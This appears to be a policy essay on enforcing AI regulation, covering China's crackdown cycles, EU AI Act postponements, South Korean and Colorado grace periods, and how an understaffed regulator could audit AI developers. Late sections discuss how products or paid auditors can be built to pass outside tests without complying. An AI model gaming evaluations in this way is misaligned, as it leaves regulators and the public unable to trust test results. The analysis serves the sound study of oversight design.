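Between campaigns, Chinese regulators have been fairly lenient towards AI developers. A draft rule of April 2023 would have made providers of generative AI responsible for the accuracy of their training data and set specific fines for violations. The final version, issued three months later, called for measures to improve accuracy, dropped those fines and exempted systems that the public can't use. Regulators have been much less tolerant of politically sensitive output, which providers have to prevent before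 they launch a chatbot.

The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang explains this combination in *High Wire* (2024), a book about China's regulation of technology companies. When the leadership wants growth, an official who obstructs a favoured industry risks his career, so regulators hold back and problems accumulate. Bad news reaches the top slowly because few officials want to deliver it. Once the leadership becomes alarmed, agencies compete to show their loyalty by acting harshly. The economic damage eventually persuades leaders to relent.

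China's internet companies went through this cycle from 2020. Regulators halted the share offering of the payments company Ant Group in November 2020, fined its affiliate Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) in 2021, and fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan in 2022. As the economy weakened, officials began promising support for the same industry.

In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang makes a similar argument about AI. She thinks China's AI rules offer the public little protection and mainly signal to companies and local governments that the state wants the industry to grow. This may help Chinese developers in the short term, but she warns that it could let risks build up until a serious accident happens. Judging by her account of the earlier cycle, a harsh crackdown would then be likely.

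Her theory fits the internet crackdown well, but that is only one full cycle. The pandemic and a property crisis were also hurting the economy at the time, so it is hard to say how much the damage from regulation persuaded leaders to change course. AI may also follow a different path because China's leaders see it as essential to competing with the United States. They might respond to an accident by punishing one company and continuing to protect the rest.

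### Signs of political targeting

An honest regulator with too few investigators will not pursue most violators, and some of those it does pursue will be critics of the government. A single case therefore rarely shows whether officials chose the target for political reasons.

The best evidence of a political motive is usually how officials treated similar companies. In the San Francisco laundry case, officials made almost 300 decisions under one rule, and the applicant's nationality predicted nearly all of them. There are too few AI developers to show a pattern like that. The government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose inner workings nobody fully understands, which suggests that it didn't exclude Anthropic because of its technology. But other suppliers hadn't insisted on the same restrictions, so the comparison can't show whether the government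 excluded Anthropic for its speech or for its contract terms.

The timing of enforcement is easy to misread. Hegseth announced the punishment a day after Amodei's public refusal, but the deadline also expired on the day of the announcement. The date is therefore consistent with both retaliation for refusing publicly and enforcement of the deadline. Timing would be stronger evidence of a political motive if a regulator opened a case soon after a company criticised a minister and nothing else had changed.

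Officials sometimes state their motives. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Trump called it a "radical left, woke company". Lin treated such statements as direct evidence of retaliation, while Katsas thought such rhetoric was seldom a sound basis for judging whether an official action was lawful. An angry official may also have a good reason to act. Insults are more useful for identifying bad motives in careless officials, because careful ones won't write theirs down.

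An outsider can also check whether officials analysed the problem before announcing the penalty, and whether the penalty fits the problem they described. A ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors went far beyond the risk of unreliable software in military systems. This counts against the government's explanation, though officials in a hurry can overreach without a political motive. An official's earlier position in different circumstances, like Ferguson's vote in the Rytr case, is better evidence that a decision was sincere. For the same reason, criteria that a regulator publishes before it knows whom they will affect can be a safeguard.

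A series of cases is much more informative than a single case. Suppose 30% of the companies in an industry have criticised the government. If officials chose targets at random, their first target would have a 30% chance of being a critic, so one such case is very weak evidence of political targeting. The chance that at least eight of their first ten targets were critics would be only about 0.2%. Chance would then be a poor explanation, but politics would not be the only other explanation. The largest AI developers speak most about policy and also build the riskiest models, so a researcher would have to compare critics with equally large companies that had stayed quiet.

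All these signs are better for detecting punishment than leniency. Lin could examine the government's reasoning because Anthropic sued and officials had to hand over their records. A company that a regulator quietly spares has no reason to sue, and after *United States v. Texas* it is hard for anyone else to sue. The TikTok delays were unusual in that Trump announced them and companies wanted the promise in writing. If a regulator drops an AI case after a call from a minister, there may be no public record that the case existed.

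## Announced leniency: grace periods, postponements and amnesties

Governments often announce leniency in advance, sometimes in the law itself. This is easier to defend than quietly dropping a case, which leaves little evidence of the leniency. Everyone can read the terms, and companies can use the extra time to prepare. Announced leniency works only if companies believe it will end, and a government that has already moved a deadline gives them reason to doubt that.

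### Four ways to delay or lift a duty

Suppose a company sells hiring software without a risk assessment that a new law requires. During a grace period, the company is breaking the law, but officials won't penalise it. If the legislature has postponed the law's start date, the company isn't breaking the law, because the duty hasn't taken effect. An exemption for existing products would protect the company if it was selling the software before a cut-off date. If the legislature has given an agency the power to waive the rule, the agency can lift the duty for this kind of software.

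| Tool | Who usually decides | Who benefits | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace period | The regulator or the legislature | Everyone the duty binds | On an announced date, unless officials extend it |
| Postponed start date | The legislature | Everyone the duty would have bound | On the new date, unless the legislature moves it again |
| Exemption for existing products | The legislature | Companies already on the market | When the product changes significantly or its maker withdraws it |
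| Statutory waiver | An agency, using criteria in the law | The companies or services the agency selects | When the agency reverses its decision |

A customer may still be able to sue a company that relies on a grace period, and officials can penalise a violation that continues after the period ends. A valid waiver removes both risks for as long as it lasts.

Forbearance in Holland's sense requires a government that could enforce the law, so not every grace period qualifies. South Korea's government can investigate AI companies and has chosen to hold back, but the EU's AI Office had no power to fine model providers during the first year of their duties.

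Daniel Deacon's *Administrative Forbearance* (2016) studies waiver powers. Deacon defines "forbearance" more narrowly than Holland does, as an agency's power to deprive a statute of legal effect with the legislature's authorisation. His main example is American telecommunications law. Since 1996 the Federal Communications Commission has had to stop applying a rule to telephone companies if the rule is not needed to keep prices and practices fair or to protect consumers, and lifting it would serve the public interest. In 2015 the Commission brought broadband under the same law but used this power to exempt it from 27 of the law's provisions and more than 700 regulations.

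A waiver of this kind has advantages over a promise not to enforce, because the agency has to apply criteria that the legislature wrote, publish its reasons and defend them in court. President Trump had to do none of this when he suspended the TikTok law. But these checks can fail if the waiver is badly designed. American law grants a telephone company's request automatically if the Commission doesn't reject it in time. In 2006 the commissioners split two to two on a request from Verizon, so Verizon got its waiver without official reasons. A court then held that it could not review the result because the agency had taken no action.

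The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, creates a similar power with a safer default. By August 2027 the European Commission must identify cases where older safety laws for products such as medical devices already give equivalent protection, and can then limit the AI Act's duties for those products. The duties stay in place if the Commission does nothing, and the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block its decision within three months.

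### The AI Act's moving dates

The AI Act now uses all four tools. Some of its original dates have held and others haven't.

| Duty | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on new general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for providers of these models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models sold before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
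| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Providers of general-purpose models had a one-year grace period. Their duties began in August 2025, but they could not yet be fined, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline kept by the European Parliament's research service. The grace period ended on schedule, and the AI Office sent its first information requests within weeks. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Leading developers replace their best models several times in two years, so this longer period mostly covers models that are no longer the most capable.

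The European Commission made a further concession to companies that signed its code of practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the duties on general-purpose models. It published the code only three weeks before those duties began. If signatories didn't carry out every commitment immediately, the AI Office would "consider them to act in good faith" and help them comply. It would focus enforcement on whether they followed the code. Companies that didn't sign would have to demonstrate compliance in another way, and the Commission warned that they might receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

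The Commission's good-faith treatment of companies that signed the code is selective enforcement by a published criterion. The AI Office knows less about companies that haven't told it which measures they take, so it makes sense for a small staff to spend more time on them. However, signing doesn't guarantee compliance. OpenAI signed the code and later failed to submit a required incident report. The Commission also set no end date for this treatment, although its reason, that the code was new, becomes weaker every month.

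### Why the EU postponed the high-risk rules

Lawmakers adopted the postponement on 8 July 2026, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the rules for high-risk uses were due to start. By then, companies that had prepared for the original date had probably spent a good deal of money that competitors betting on a delay had saved.

The amending regulation gives two main reasons for the postponement. Member states were late in setting up their national authorities, and technical standards were not ready. A company that follows a harmonised EU standard is legally presumed to comply with the duty that standard covers. Without the standards, companies have to work out for themselves what the law requires. The Commission asked the European standards bodies to write them in May 2023, and the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By late October 2026, according to the European Parliament,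 they had published one, on quality management.

Politicians also argued that the delay would help European companies compete. The European Parliament's press release on the vote, *AI Act* (2026), describes the aim as supporting companies while keeping the law's main provisions. According to the regulation, starting without standards would also have raised compliance costs significantly. This is plausible, since a company might build a system for testing its product and then have to replace it when the standard appeared.

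Critics disagree about what was wrong with the postponement. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". In her view, the EU only gained time. Digital rights groups objected that people would have to wait longer for protection against faulty or discriminatory systems. Both objections have some merit, because the postponement leaves most of the burden on companies in place and leaves the public without these protections in the meantime.

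The postponement also rewarded the governments that caused part of the problem. National ministers vote on EU laws, so countries that had failed to appoint an authority on time could vote to postpone the rules it was supposed to enforce.

The amendments also changed what some rules require. Since February 2025, companies had had to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, but staff no longer have to reach any particular level. Machinery makers left the Act's main high-risk regime and will follow similar requirements under their own safety law. Lawmakers evidently don't think every AI rule needs years of preparation, because they also banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of people without their consent, and that ban applied from 2 December 2026, less than five months after they adopted it.

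### The exemption for products already on sale

The postponement also gives companies more time to qualify for the exemption for existing products. If a company lawfully sells one copy of a high-risk system before the rules start, it can keep selling that system afterwards with no additional duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. The European Union calls this a "grace period", but it has no end date except for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030.

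Lawmakers moved the start date of the rules for hiring software from August 2026 to December 2027, which gave companies another 16 months to bring exempt products to market. A company that first sells its product on 1 December 2027 may never have to comply for that version, while a competitor that launches a day later has to comply in full.

Software changes often, so many exempt products may soon stop being exempt. But the exemption also gives companies a reason to avoid changes. The economist Robert Stavins (2006), in *Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, describes this problem in American pollution law, which set stricter limits for new power plants than for old ones and so encouraged companies to keep old plants running. A company that finds a bias in its hiring tool might prefer a small patch to a redesign that would make the whole Act apply to the product. Competition limits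 this, since customers may leave a supplier that doesn't improve its software.

### South Korea's suspension of fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Among other things, it requires companies to tell people in advance when they use generative AI or "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that can seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights. The maximum fine for failing to do so is 30 million won (about $20,000). The government promised not to investigate or fine companies for at least a year.

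That year ends in January 2027. On 8 December the Korea Enterprises Federation, which represents employers, said it had asked the government for an extension, according to 김 (2026), in *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”*. The federation argued that officials had neither explained clearly how to meet the transparency duty nor finished the detailed rules for high-impact AI. An AI developer it quoted feared having to rebuild a system built to the current provisional criteria. The government had not announced a decision.

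The federation's complaint has some basis. By late September the science ministry's support desk had received 461 online questions, including 212 about transparency and 117 about whether a system counted as high-impact (조, 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*). The ministry's guidelines let companies mark AI-generated content invisibly, for example in a file's metadata, but companies that do so must also tell users in words at least once. Some companies therefore see little point in the invisible mark.

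Members of parliament added to the uncertainty with nine bills to amend the act between 22 June and 3 August (안 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). One would exempt simple editing, such as colour correction, from the labelling duty. Others would add duties, including for AI agents. In October another business group, the Federation of Korean Industries, proposed 19 changes and complained that AI tools for employees face the same rules as services for customers (박 2026, *사내용 AI까지 규제?*). Companies therefore have good reason to wait and see which proposals succeed.

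Supporters see the Korean approach as a model. 심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례*, reports that Amazon's cloud business praised Korea for putting guidance before punishment. Amazon sells AI services in Korea, so it has an interest in lenient rules, and nobody has yet shown that guidance improved compliance. In a survey of 101 start-ups, only 2% had a plan and were preparing, but the survey became public in January, the month the act took effect, so it describes companies' starting point rather than what they did with the extra year.

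The government could have learned more if it had suspended only the fines and continued investigating. Officials who investigate without imposing penalties find out how many companies comply and which instructions companies misunderstand, whereas support desk staff hear only from companies that know about the law and care enough to ask.

### Colorado's three start dates

Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems in May 2024, to take effect on 1 February 2026. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and urged legislators to revise it before then, so companies had reason to expect changes from the start. In August 2025 legislators postponed the law to 30 June 2026. On 14 May 2026, less than seven weeks before that date, the state repealed and replaced the law, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026).

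The new law, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, covers automated tools that influence important decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. Companies have to tell people when they use such a tool, explain an unfavourable decision within 30 days and offer a human review. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes the law as narrower than the 2024 version, which the state never implemented. A company that prepared early for the original law may have paid for work that the new one doesn't require.

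There has been some confusion about whether Colorado will enforce its new AI law. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was on hold because xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had sued over the earlier law in April. But on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January as the start date, and the attorney general's draft rules use the same date, so it appears to stand.

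In a letter accompanying the October draft of the rules, the attorney general's department said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapted. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this statement doesn't bind the department and defines neither term. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months after publication of the final rules, a formal grace period, or staged dates. Failing that, it wanted the department to write its lenient policy into the rules.

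The Chamber's concern about the letter is reasonable, because a company can't plan around the word "egregious", and Colorado will elect new attorneys general who may read it differently. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups in technology, banking and other industries also complained about the short preparation time. Consumer and privacy groups, including EPIC, asked for stronger rules in the same consultation.

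Until 1 January 2030, Colorado's AI law itself gives a company 60 days to correct a violation before the state can penalise it, unless the violation was intentional or repeated (葉, 2026, *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見*). This "cure period" works like a grace period that starts separately for each company when officials contact it. Since a company can avoid a penalty by correcting a first violation in time, one that expects to escape officials' notice has little reason to comply before they contact it.

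### Waiting for the next extension

A company's decision to prepare for a deadline depends on how likely it thinks a postponement is. Suppose a company that prepares in time would waste €400,000 if the government then changed the date and the rules. If it waits and the deadline holds, hurried work and the risk of a fine will cost it €600,000. Waiting is cheaper once the company puts the chance of a postponement above 60%:

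0.6 × €400,000 = 0.4 × €600,000 = €240,000

If most companies think a postponement is likely, few will be ready, and this gives the government a good reason to postpone. If it does, the companies that waited will have been right, and they will be more confident of another postponement next time.

Small fines give companies more reason to wait for an extension. If being unprepared in South Korea cost a company only the maximum fine of $20,000, and preparing too early wasted $40,000, the company would do better to wait even if it thought the chance of an extension was only 35%. This calculation leaves out repeated fines and bad publicity, which could make companies more cautious.

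Such a cycle can last many years, as it did with American identity cards. In 2005 Congress passed the REAL ID Act, which required stricter driving licences for purposes such as boarding domestic flights, with a deadline in May 2008. Many states and travellers weren't ready, and the federal government kept extending the deadline. Airports began enforcing the rule in May 2025, 17 years late, but still let people without the new cards fly after extra checks.

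Delay also gives companies a reason to seek more delay. A firm that builds a product during a grace period may design it without the records or human review that the law will eventually require. Adding these later can cost more than including them from the start, so each year of leniency gives the firm a stronger reason to lobby for another. Customers who have come to depend on the product may join in. The people the rule would protect rarely organise in the same way.

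### Peru's moving cut-off for squatters

Squatters invest in their homes when authorities are lenient. A family may start with a hut of matting and replace it with a brick house as eviction becomes less likely. After several years, removing the family means destroying the house, which is one reason courts in Lima came to regard eviction as impractical.

Peru has repeatedly turned this tolerance into legal ownership. A 1961 law recognised existing settlements and was meant to prevent new ones. The titling programme of the 1990s covered settlements formed by March 1996. In 2006 Congress extended eligibility to settlements formed on state land by 31 December 2004, and in 2020 it moved the cut-off to 31 December 2015. A family that occupied land in 2010 therefore could not seek a title under this programme until 2020.

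Peru's Congress chose each cut-off date after it had passed, so nobody could rush to occupy land in response to the announcement. The EU's exemption for existing AI products lacks this protection, because companies have known since July 2026 that they have until December 2027 to qualify. But a past cut-off discourages newcomers only if they think it is the last one, and Peruvian squatters had good reason to expect another.

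Legalisation did help many of the people who received titles. *Property Rights and Investment in Urban Slums* (Field, 2005) found that it raised the rate of home renovation in Peru by more than two-thirds. Refusing to legalise old settlements leaves families insecure for decades, so each extension may be reasonable on its own even if repeated extensions encourage new invasions. It is also unclear how many invasions the extensions caused, since people also occupied land because they had nowhere affordable to live.

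The comparison with AI has limits. Squatters attract more sympathy than software companies, and they can't comply without losing their homes, whereas a software company can usually comply with a new rule without withdrawing its product. Entrenchment is therefore more likely where compliance is technically difficult or where a public service relies on the product, such as when a hospital has reorganised its work around a diagnostic system.

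### Repeated tax amnesties

A tax amnesty lets people pay overdue taxes without some or all of the usual penalties. Governments like amnesties because they bring in money quickly, and most American states have held at least one since the early 1980s. Officials usually describe an amnesty as a last chance before stricter enforcement.

Tax amnesties mostly disappoint after the first payments come in. In *Tax Amnesties and Compliance in the Long Run*, James Alm and William Beck (1993) found that Colorado's 1985 amnesty had no lasting effect on the state's tax collections. Repeating an amnesty appears to do more damage. Hari Luitel and Russell Sobel (2007) compared American states in *The Revenue Impact of Repeated Tax Amnesties* and found that later amnesties raised less money than the first and added to long-run losses. The likely reason is that taxpayers who have seen more than one amnesty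 expect another, and can delay payment until it comes.

States tend to hold amnesties when they are short of money, so some later losses may reflect a weak economy. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem, though their participants risk only small sums. In *Amazing Grace*, Alm, McKee and Beck (1990) had people report income and pay tax in a simple game. Compliance fell after an amnesty but rose if stricter enforcement followed.

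Unlike an amnesty, an AI grace period usually comes before a rule has been enforced, when honest companies may not know how to comply. A first grace period is therefore easier to justify than a first amnesty. A second grace period is much more like a repeated amnesty, because it mainly benefits companies that did not use the first.

### Evidence that extra time helps

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gave companies two years between its adoption in 2016 and its start on 25 May 2018. In *We Value Your Privacy* (2019), Martin Degeling, Christine Utz and colleagues tracked 6,579 popular European websites before and after the start date. By that date 84.5% of the sites had a privacy policy, and in some countries up to 15.7% of sites had added one. Almost three-quarters of the sites that already had a policy updated it close to the deadline, and improvement slowed noticeably afterwards.

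This suggests that companies respond to a start date they believe in, although many wait until the last few weeks before it. It doesn't show that two years worked better than one. The researchers also measured privacy policies, not how the sites handled data.

Some evidence also suggests that cure periods can help a small office resolve most violations with only a letter. California's privacy law originally gave companies 30 days to correct a violation after the attorney general notified them. In July 2021, a year after enforcement began, the attorney general reported that 75% of the companies that received a letter had complied within that time. The others were still within their 30 days or under investigation.

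But officials had already caught these companies, often for something visible on a website, such as a missing link for opting out of the sale of personal data. The figure does not cover companies that never received a letter. A cure period would probably work less well for an AI duty whose violations are not visible from outside, because officials would struggle to check whether the company had corrected them.

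### What makes a deadline believable

A deadline is more believable when leniency ends unless someone acts to extend it. Colorado's general privacy law also gave companies 60 days to correct violations, and that right expired on 1 January 2025, as legislators had planned. The EU's grace period for general-purpose models ended the same way. South Korea's grace period is less firm because the government promised "at least" a year and can extend it without parliament changing the act.

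A date set in a statute can still be postponed, as the EU's high-risk rules and Colorado's first AI law both show. The EU kept its date for general-purpose models but moved the one for high-risk systems, though both were in the same act. The most plausible explanation is that it was better prepared to enforce the general-purpose rules. By August 2026 the AI Office had staff and a code of practice, and only a few dozen companies to supervise. The high-risk rules needed standards that didn't exist and authorities in 27 countries, several of which had appointed none.

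Before the new December 2027 date for high-risk systems, the Commission has to publish guidelines on how the Act fits with product-safety law by 1 August 2027, and guidance on monitoring products after sale by 2 September. The standards bodies still have most of their work to finish. If these documents are late, companies will have good reason to expect another postponement, despite the regulation's language about avoiding "further delays". At present, the August 2027 date for older general-purpose models looks considerably more likely to hold than the December date.

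EU lawmakers made a helpful choice when they fixed the start dates of the high-risk rules at December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission had proposed starting the rules when standards became available, with those dates only as the latest possible ones. A conditional start would have spared companies from having to comply without standards, but companies also sit on the committees that write the standards, and some would have gained from slow work. With fixed dates, slow work leaves them with less guidance when the rules take effect.

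Officials' actions during the grace period also affect whether companies expect it to end. A regulator can show that it will be able to act by collecting documents, testing products and telling companies privately what they would have been fined for. If a company hears nothing for a year, it may reasonably doubt that anyone is preparing to check it. In this respect, South Korea was wrong to suspend investigations as well as fines.

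A government's reputation for keeping to its dates matters most where the drawbacks of doing so are obvious. The Korean government can't credibly fine companies in January for breaking rules it hasn't finished writing. But some of the act's duties are already clear enough, such as the duty to tell people that they are using generative AI. If the government extends the suspension for those duties too, companies will have little reason to believe the next date it announces.

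## How to phase in AI oversight

Companies are more likely to believe a deadline if the regulator can plausibly check their work soon after it. A government can make such checks feasible by applying the rules to fewer companies at first or by giving the regulator more help. Before choosing, it needs to know roughly how many cases a given staff can handle.

### What 40 people can check

In a purely illustrative example, a regulator has 40 staff, slightly more than the 36 people Stan counted in the AI Office's evaluation unit. Half of them write guidance, help with technical standards and run the office. The other 20 handle cases. A deep review, in which investigators test a model themselves and read the company's internal records, takes two staff-years. A document check takes a tenth of a staff-year, or about a month of one person's work. The regulator can therefore complete ten deep reviews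 a year, 200 document checks, or a mix of the two.

OpenAI's report on its GPT-6 Astra model shows how document checks and deep reviews differ. Martino Lena notes that when Astra refused a dangerous task in a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, on the cautious assumption that the model could have done the task. An official doing a document check can confirm that OpenAI disclosed this choice, but would need a deep review to find out whether it was equally cautious in the rest of its testing.

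Suppose a rule binds 200 companies. Forty have no risk assessment, and another 20 have an impressive assessment that hides inadequate safety tests. The regulator picks companies at random and looks at each one at most once a year. A document check always reveals a missing assessment but never an inadequate test, while a deep review reveals both.

| Deep reviews | Document checks | Missing assessments found, of 40 (average) | Inadequate tests found, of 20 (average) |
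|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 40 | 0 |
| 2 | 160 | 32 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 100 | 21 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

A regulator that only checks documents would teach companies that good paperwork is enough. If it only did deep reviews, it would never look at 190 of the 200 companies and would miss 19 of the 20 inadequate tests. Splitting the staff evenly between the two would uncover only one inadequate test every two years.

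Better information would help more than a different mix of document checks and deep reviews. If whistleblowers or incident reports led officials to companies with a 50% chance of inadequate testing, ten reviews would uncover five cases instead of one. Once most companies have produced an assessment, the regulator could also change the mix by cutting document checks to 60 a year and completing seven deep reviews.

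Any such plan needs some slack. If a company fights a decision in court, the case might occupy six people for a year, time in which they could have done three deep reviews. Serious incidents, like those of summer 2026, also force officials to drop other work.

### Inspectors' choices and random selection

The best evidence on whether inspectors should choose their own targets comes from factories in Gujarat, India. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with an environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at one group of plants. The regulator had to assign the extra visits at random.

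Doubling inspections improved compliance only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits inspectors chose themselves. This probably mattered a great deal, because Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) had found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the legal limit. Owners of plants slightly over the limit therefore had much less to fear from a visit.

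When inspectors could choose which plants to visit, half of all plants received fewer than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be the dirtiest could receive ten. Duflo and colleagues estimated that the inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. That estimate comes from a simulation fitted to the experiment, so it is less certain than the finding that the extra random visits achieved little.

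A new AI regulator should expect to gain less from choosing its own targets than Gujarat's pollution regulator did. That regulator had poor information about pollution even though factory inspectors can see smoke and smell a polluted river. In its first year, an AI regulator may know so little about most companies that its choices are hardly better than chance. They could be worse than chance if officials mainly pursue companies that have annoyed a minister.

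Random audits help a regulator find out what it is missing. Officials who inspect only suspicious companies will miss violations at other companies, however common those violations are. For this reason, the US tax authority audits a random sample of tax returns. It uses the results to estimate how much tax people fail to pay and to improve the formula that selects returns for ordinary audits.

Random audits need not make enforcement much less effective. If work on chosen targets had three times the effect of work on random ones, as in Gujarat, moving a tenth of AI casework from chosen to random targets would reduce its total effect by about 7%. But small samples give only rough estimates. If officials checked 20 companies at random and found four without a risk assessment, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between 6% and 44%. Deep reviews are too expensive to do in the numbers needed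 for even that much precision. Even if ten random reviews found nothing wrong, one company in four could still be testing inadequately. Most random audits should therefore be document checks, with perhaps one deep review a year so that no company can be certain of escaping one.

Random selection can also protect companies from political targeting. From 2003 Brazil's federal government held public lotteries to choose which municipalities to audit for corruption. A minister can't easily steer a public lottery towards an opponent, although officials can still decide how thoroughly to audit those selected. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) found that a past audit reduced later corruption by about 8%.

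### Outside auditors

A regulator can stretch its staff by making companies pay private auditors, but those auditors can file false reports, as happened in Gujarat. Certain highly polluting plants there have to submit a report from an outside auditor each year. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors had to requalify every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for inaccurate reports. However, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, often paying less than the measurements cost. When independent teams repeated the measurements, they found that 29% of audits had falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. The regulator considered the reports so unreliable that it hardly used them.

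Duflo and colleagues changed the arrangement for about half of 473 plants. They assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. There was a 20% chance that an independent team would make an unannounced visit to recheck a sample of readings. In the second year, they linked auditors' pay to accuracy. Auditors became 80% less likely to report a polluting plant as compliant. The plants then cut their pollution, and the dirtiest ones cut the most. Some auditors worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so better auditors alone can't explain the improvement.

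The researchers introduced all the changes together, so nobody knows which mattered most. A government that copied only the central fund, without the rechecks, might achieve much less.

New York's audits of hiring software resemble Gujarat's original system because employers choose and pay the auditors. The same conflict of interest affects outside tests of advanced models. Deng and colleagues point out that a company that pays for an evaluation usually also decides what the evaluators look at and on what terms.

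Rechecking audits would take much of the regulator's time. If outside auditors completed 50 deep reviews a year, repeating a fifth of them in full would occupy all 20 of the illustrative regulator's caseworkers. Spot checks that took a quarter of the work would need only five. Randomly assigning auditors would also be harder than in Gujarat, because few people can evaluate an advanced model and many of them have worked for its developer or a competitor.

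### Fees, shared evaluators and automated checks

Fees on AI model providers could pay for more staff without drawing on the general budget. If caseworkers cost €150,000 each a year, 20 more would cost €3 million, or €100,000 for each of 30 providers. The EU already charges very large online platforms up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income for supervision under the Digital Services Act. A cap tied to profit would exempt any AI developer that makes a loss, however risky its models, so revenue would be a better basis. The method for calculating fees also has to be legally sound. In 2025 an EU court annulled the fees for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set its method through the wrong kind of legal act.

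A regulator funded by fees may become too eager to please the companies that pay them. American drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration for reviews since 1992, and in return the agency accepted deadlines for its decisions. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs, though agency staff disputed their data. An AI regulator could reduce this risk by charging every company a compulsory annual fee and making no promises about review speed.

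More funding won't quickly produce more experts, so regulators in several countries might share them. Uuk reports that Virkkunen called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations. The EU has also backed a proposal by Finland and Norway, with 20 other signatories, for an international body to monitor AI safety. One team could then test a model for many governments. But an evaluator without legal powers can test only the models that developers let it access. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic didn't give Britain's AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release, although days later its chief executive committed the company to hosting outside evaluators. A shared team would be more dependable if at least one member government could compel access. The members would also have to trust one another with trade secrets and information about dangerous abilities.

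Automated checks are the cheapest way to look at more products. Software can visit thousands of websites to see whether employers have posted an audit, or send thousands of requests to a chatbot. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) examines what a regulator can conclude from such outside testing. Any test covers only a sample of a model's behaviour, so its result can be wrong. If a rule let chatbots give harmful answers to no more than 1% of dangerous requests, a regulator might send 100 requests and allow one harmful answer. A chatbot with a true rate of 2% would then pass about 40% of the time, and one at exactly 1%, which complies, would fail about 26% of the time. Automation largely solves this problem, because sending 10,000 requests costs little more than sending 100.

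Companies can also design a product to pass. For example, a rule might require a hiring tool to select men and women at equal rates. A tool that selects 60% of men and 40% of women breaks the rule, and so does a tool that does the reverse. But a company that assigns each applicant to one of the two at random would select 50% of each group and pass, without improving either tool. Singh and colleagues prove that a regulator can reliably keep out rule-breakers and retain everyone else only if every random mixture of failing products also fails. Rules with several separate requirements often don't meet this condition, so adding items to a checklist can make it easier to evade.

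Automated tests can't replace deep reviews for duties that concern a company's internal safety work, but they could free staff to do more of those reviews.

### Four ways to start

A government that expects its regulator to be short of staff for several years can introduce a new law in at least four ways.

| Design | Who gains protection first | What companies learn | How officials or companies could abuse it |
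|---|---|---|---|
| All duties at once, with quiet tolerance | People whose cases reach the news or a court | To watch officials more closely than the law | Officials can threaten almost any company |
| All duties at once, with published priorities | People harmed by the violations on the list | Which duties to meet first | Politicians can shape the list to suit their friends |
| Duties that begin with the riskiest developers and widen | People exposed to the most dangerous models | When their own turn will come | Companies outside the first group can lobby to stay there |
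| Duties that begin when the regulator reaches a stated capacity | Nobody until then | To watch the regulator's budget | A government can keep the regulator small |

The one advantage of quiet tolerance over the alternatives is that no company knows it is safe from enforcement. A rejected job applicant may also be able to rely on the duty in court, whatever the regulator does. But companies with good contacts will find out what officials tolerate long before a small newcomer does, so the newcomer may pay for a full risk assessment that those competitors skip.

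A regulator that publishes its enforcement priorities gives everyone the same information. It could announce that it will first look for missing risk assessments and then for inadequate tests. Random checks outside these priorities would discourage companies from neglecting their other duties, because companies that did so would still run a small risk of being caught.

Starting with the riskiest developers makes deep reviews practical. If ten companies build the most capable models, the illustrative regulator could review each every two years and still complete 100 document checks elsewhere, but it first has to identify the right ten. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that the EU's approach implicitly assumes there are a few leading companies that officials already know about. If smaller developers reach similar abilities with new methods and less training,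 both a size threshold and the officials' list will miss them. Caputo suggests that regulators also monitor other inputs, such as data and the computing power a model uses to answer questions.

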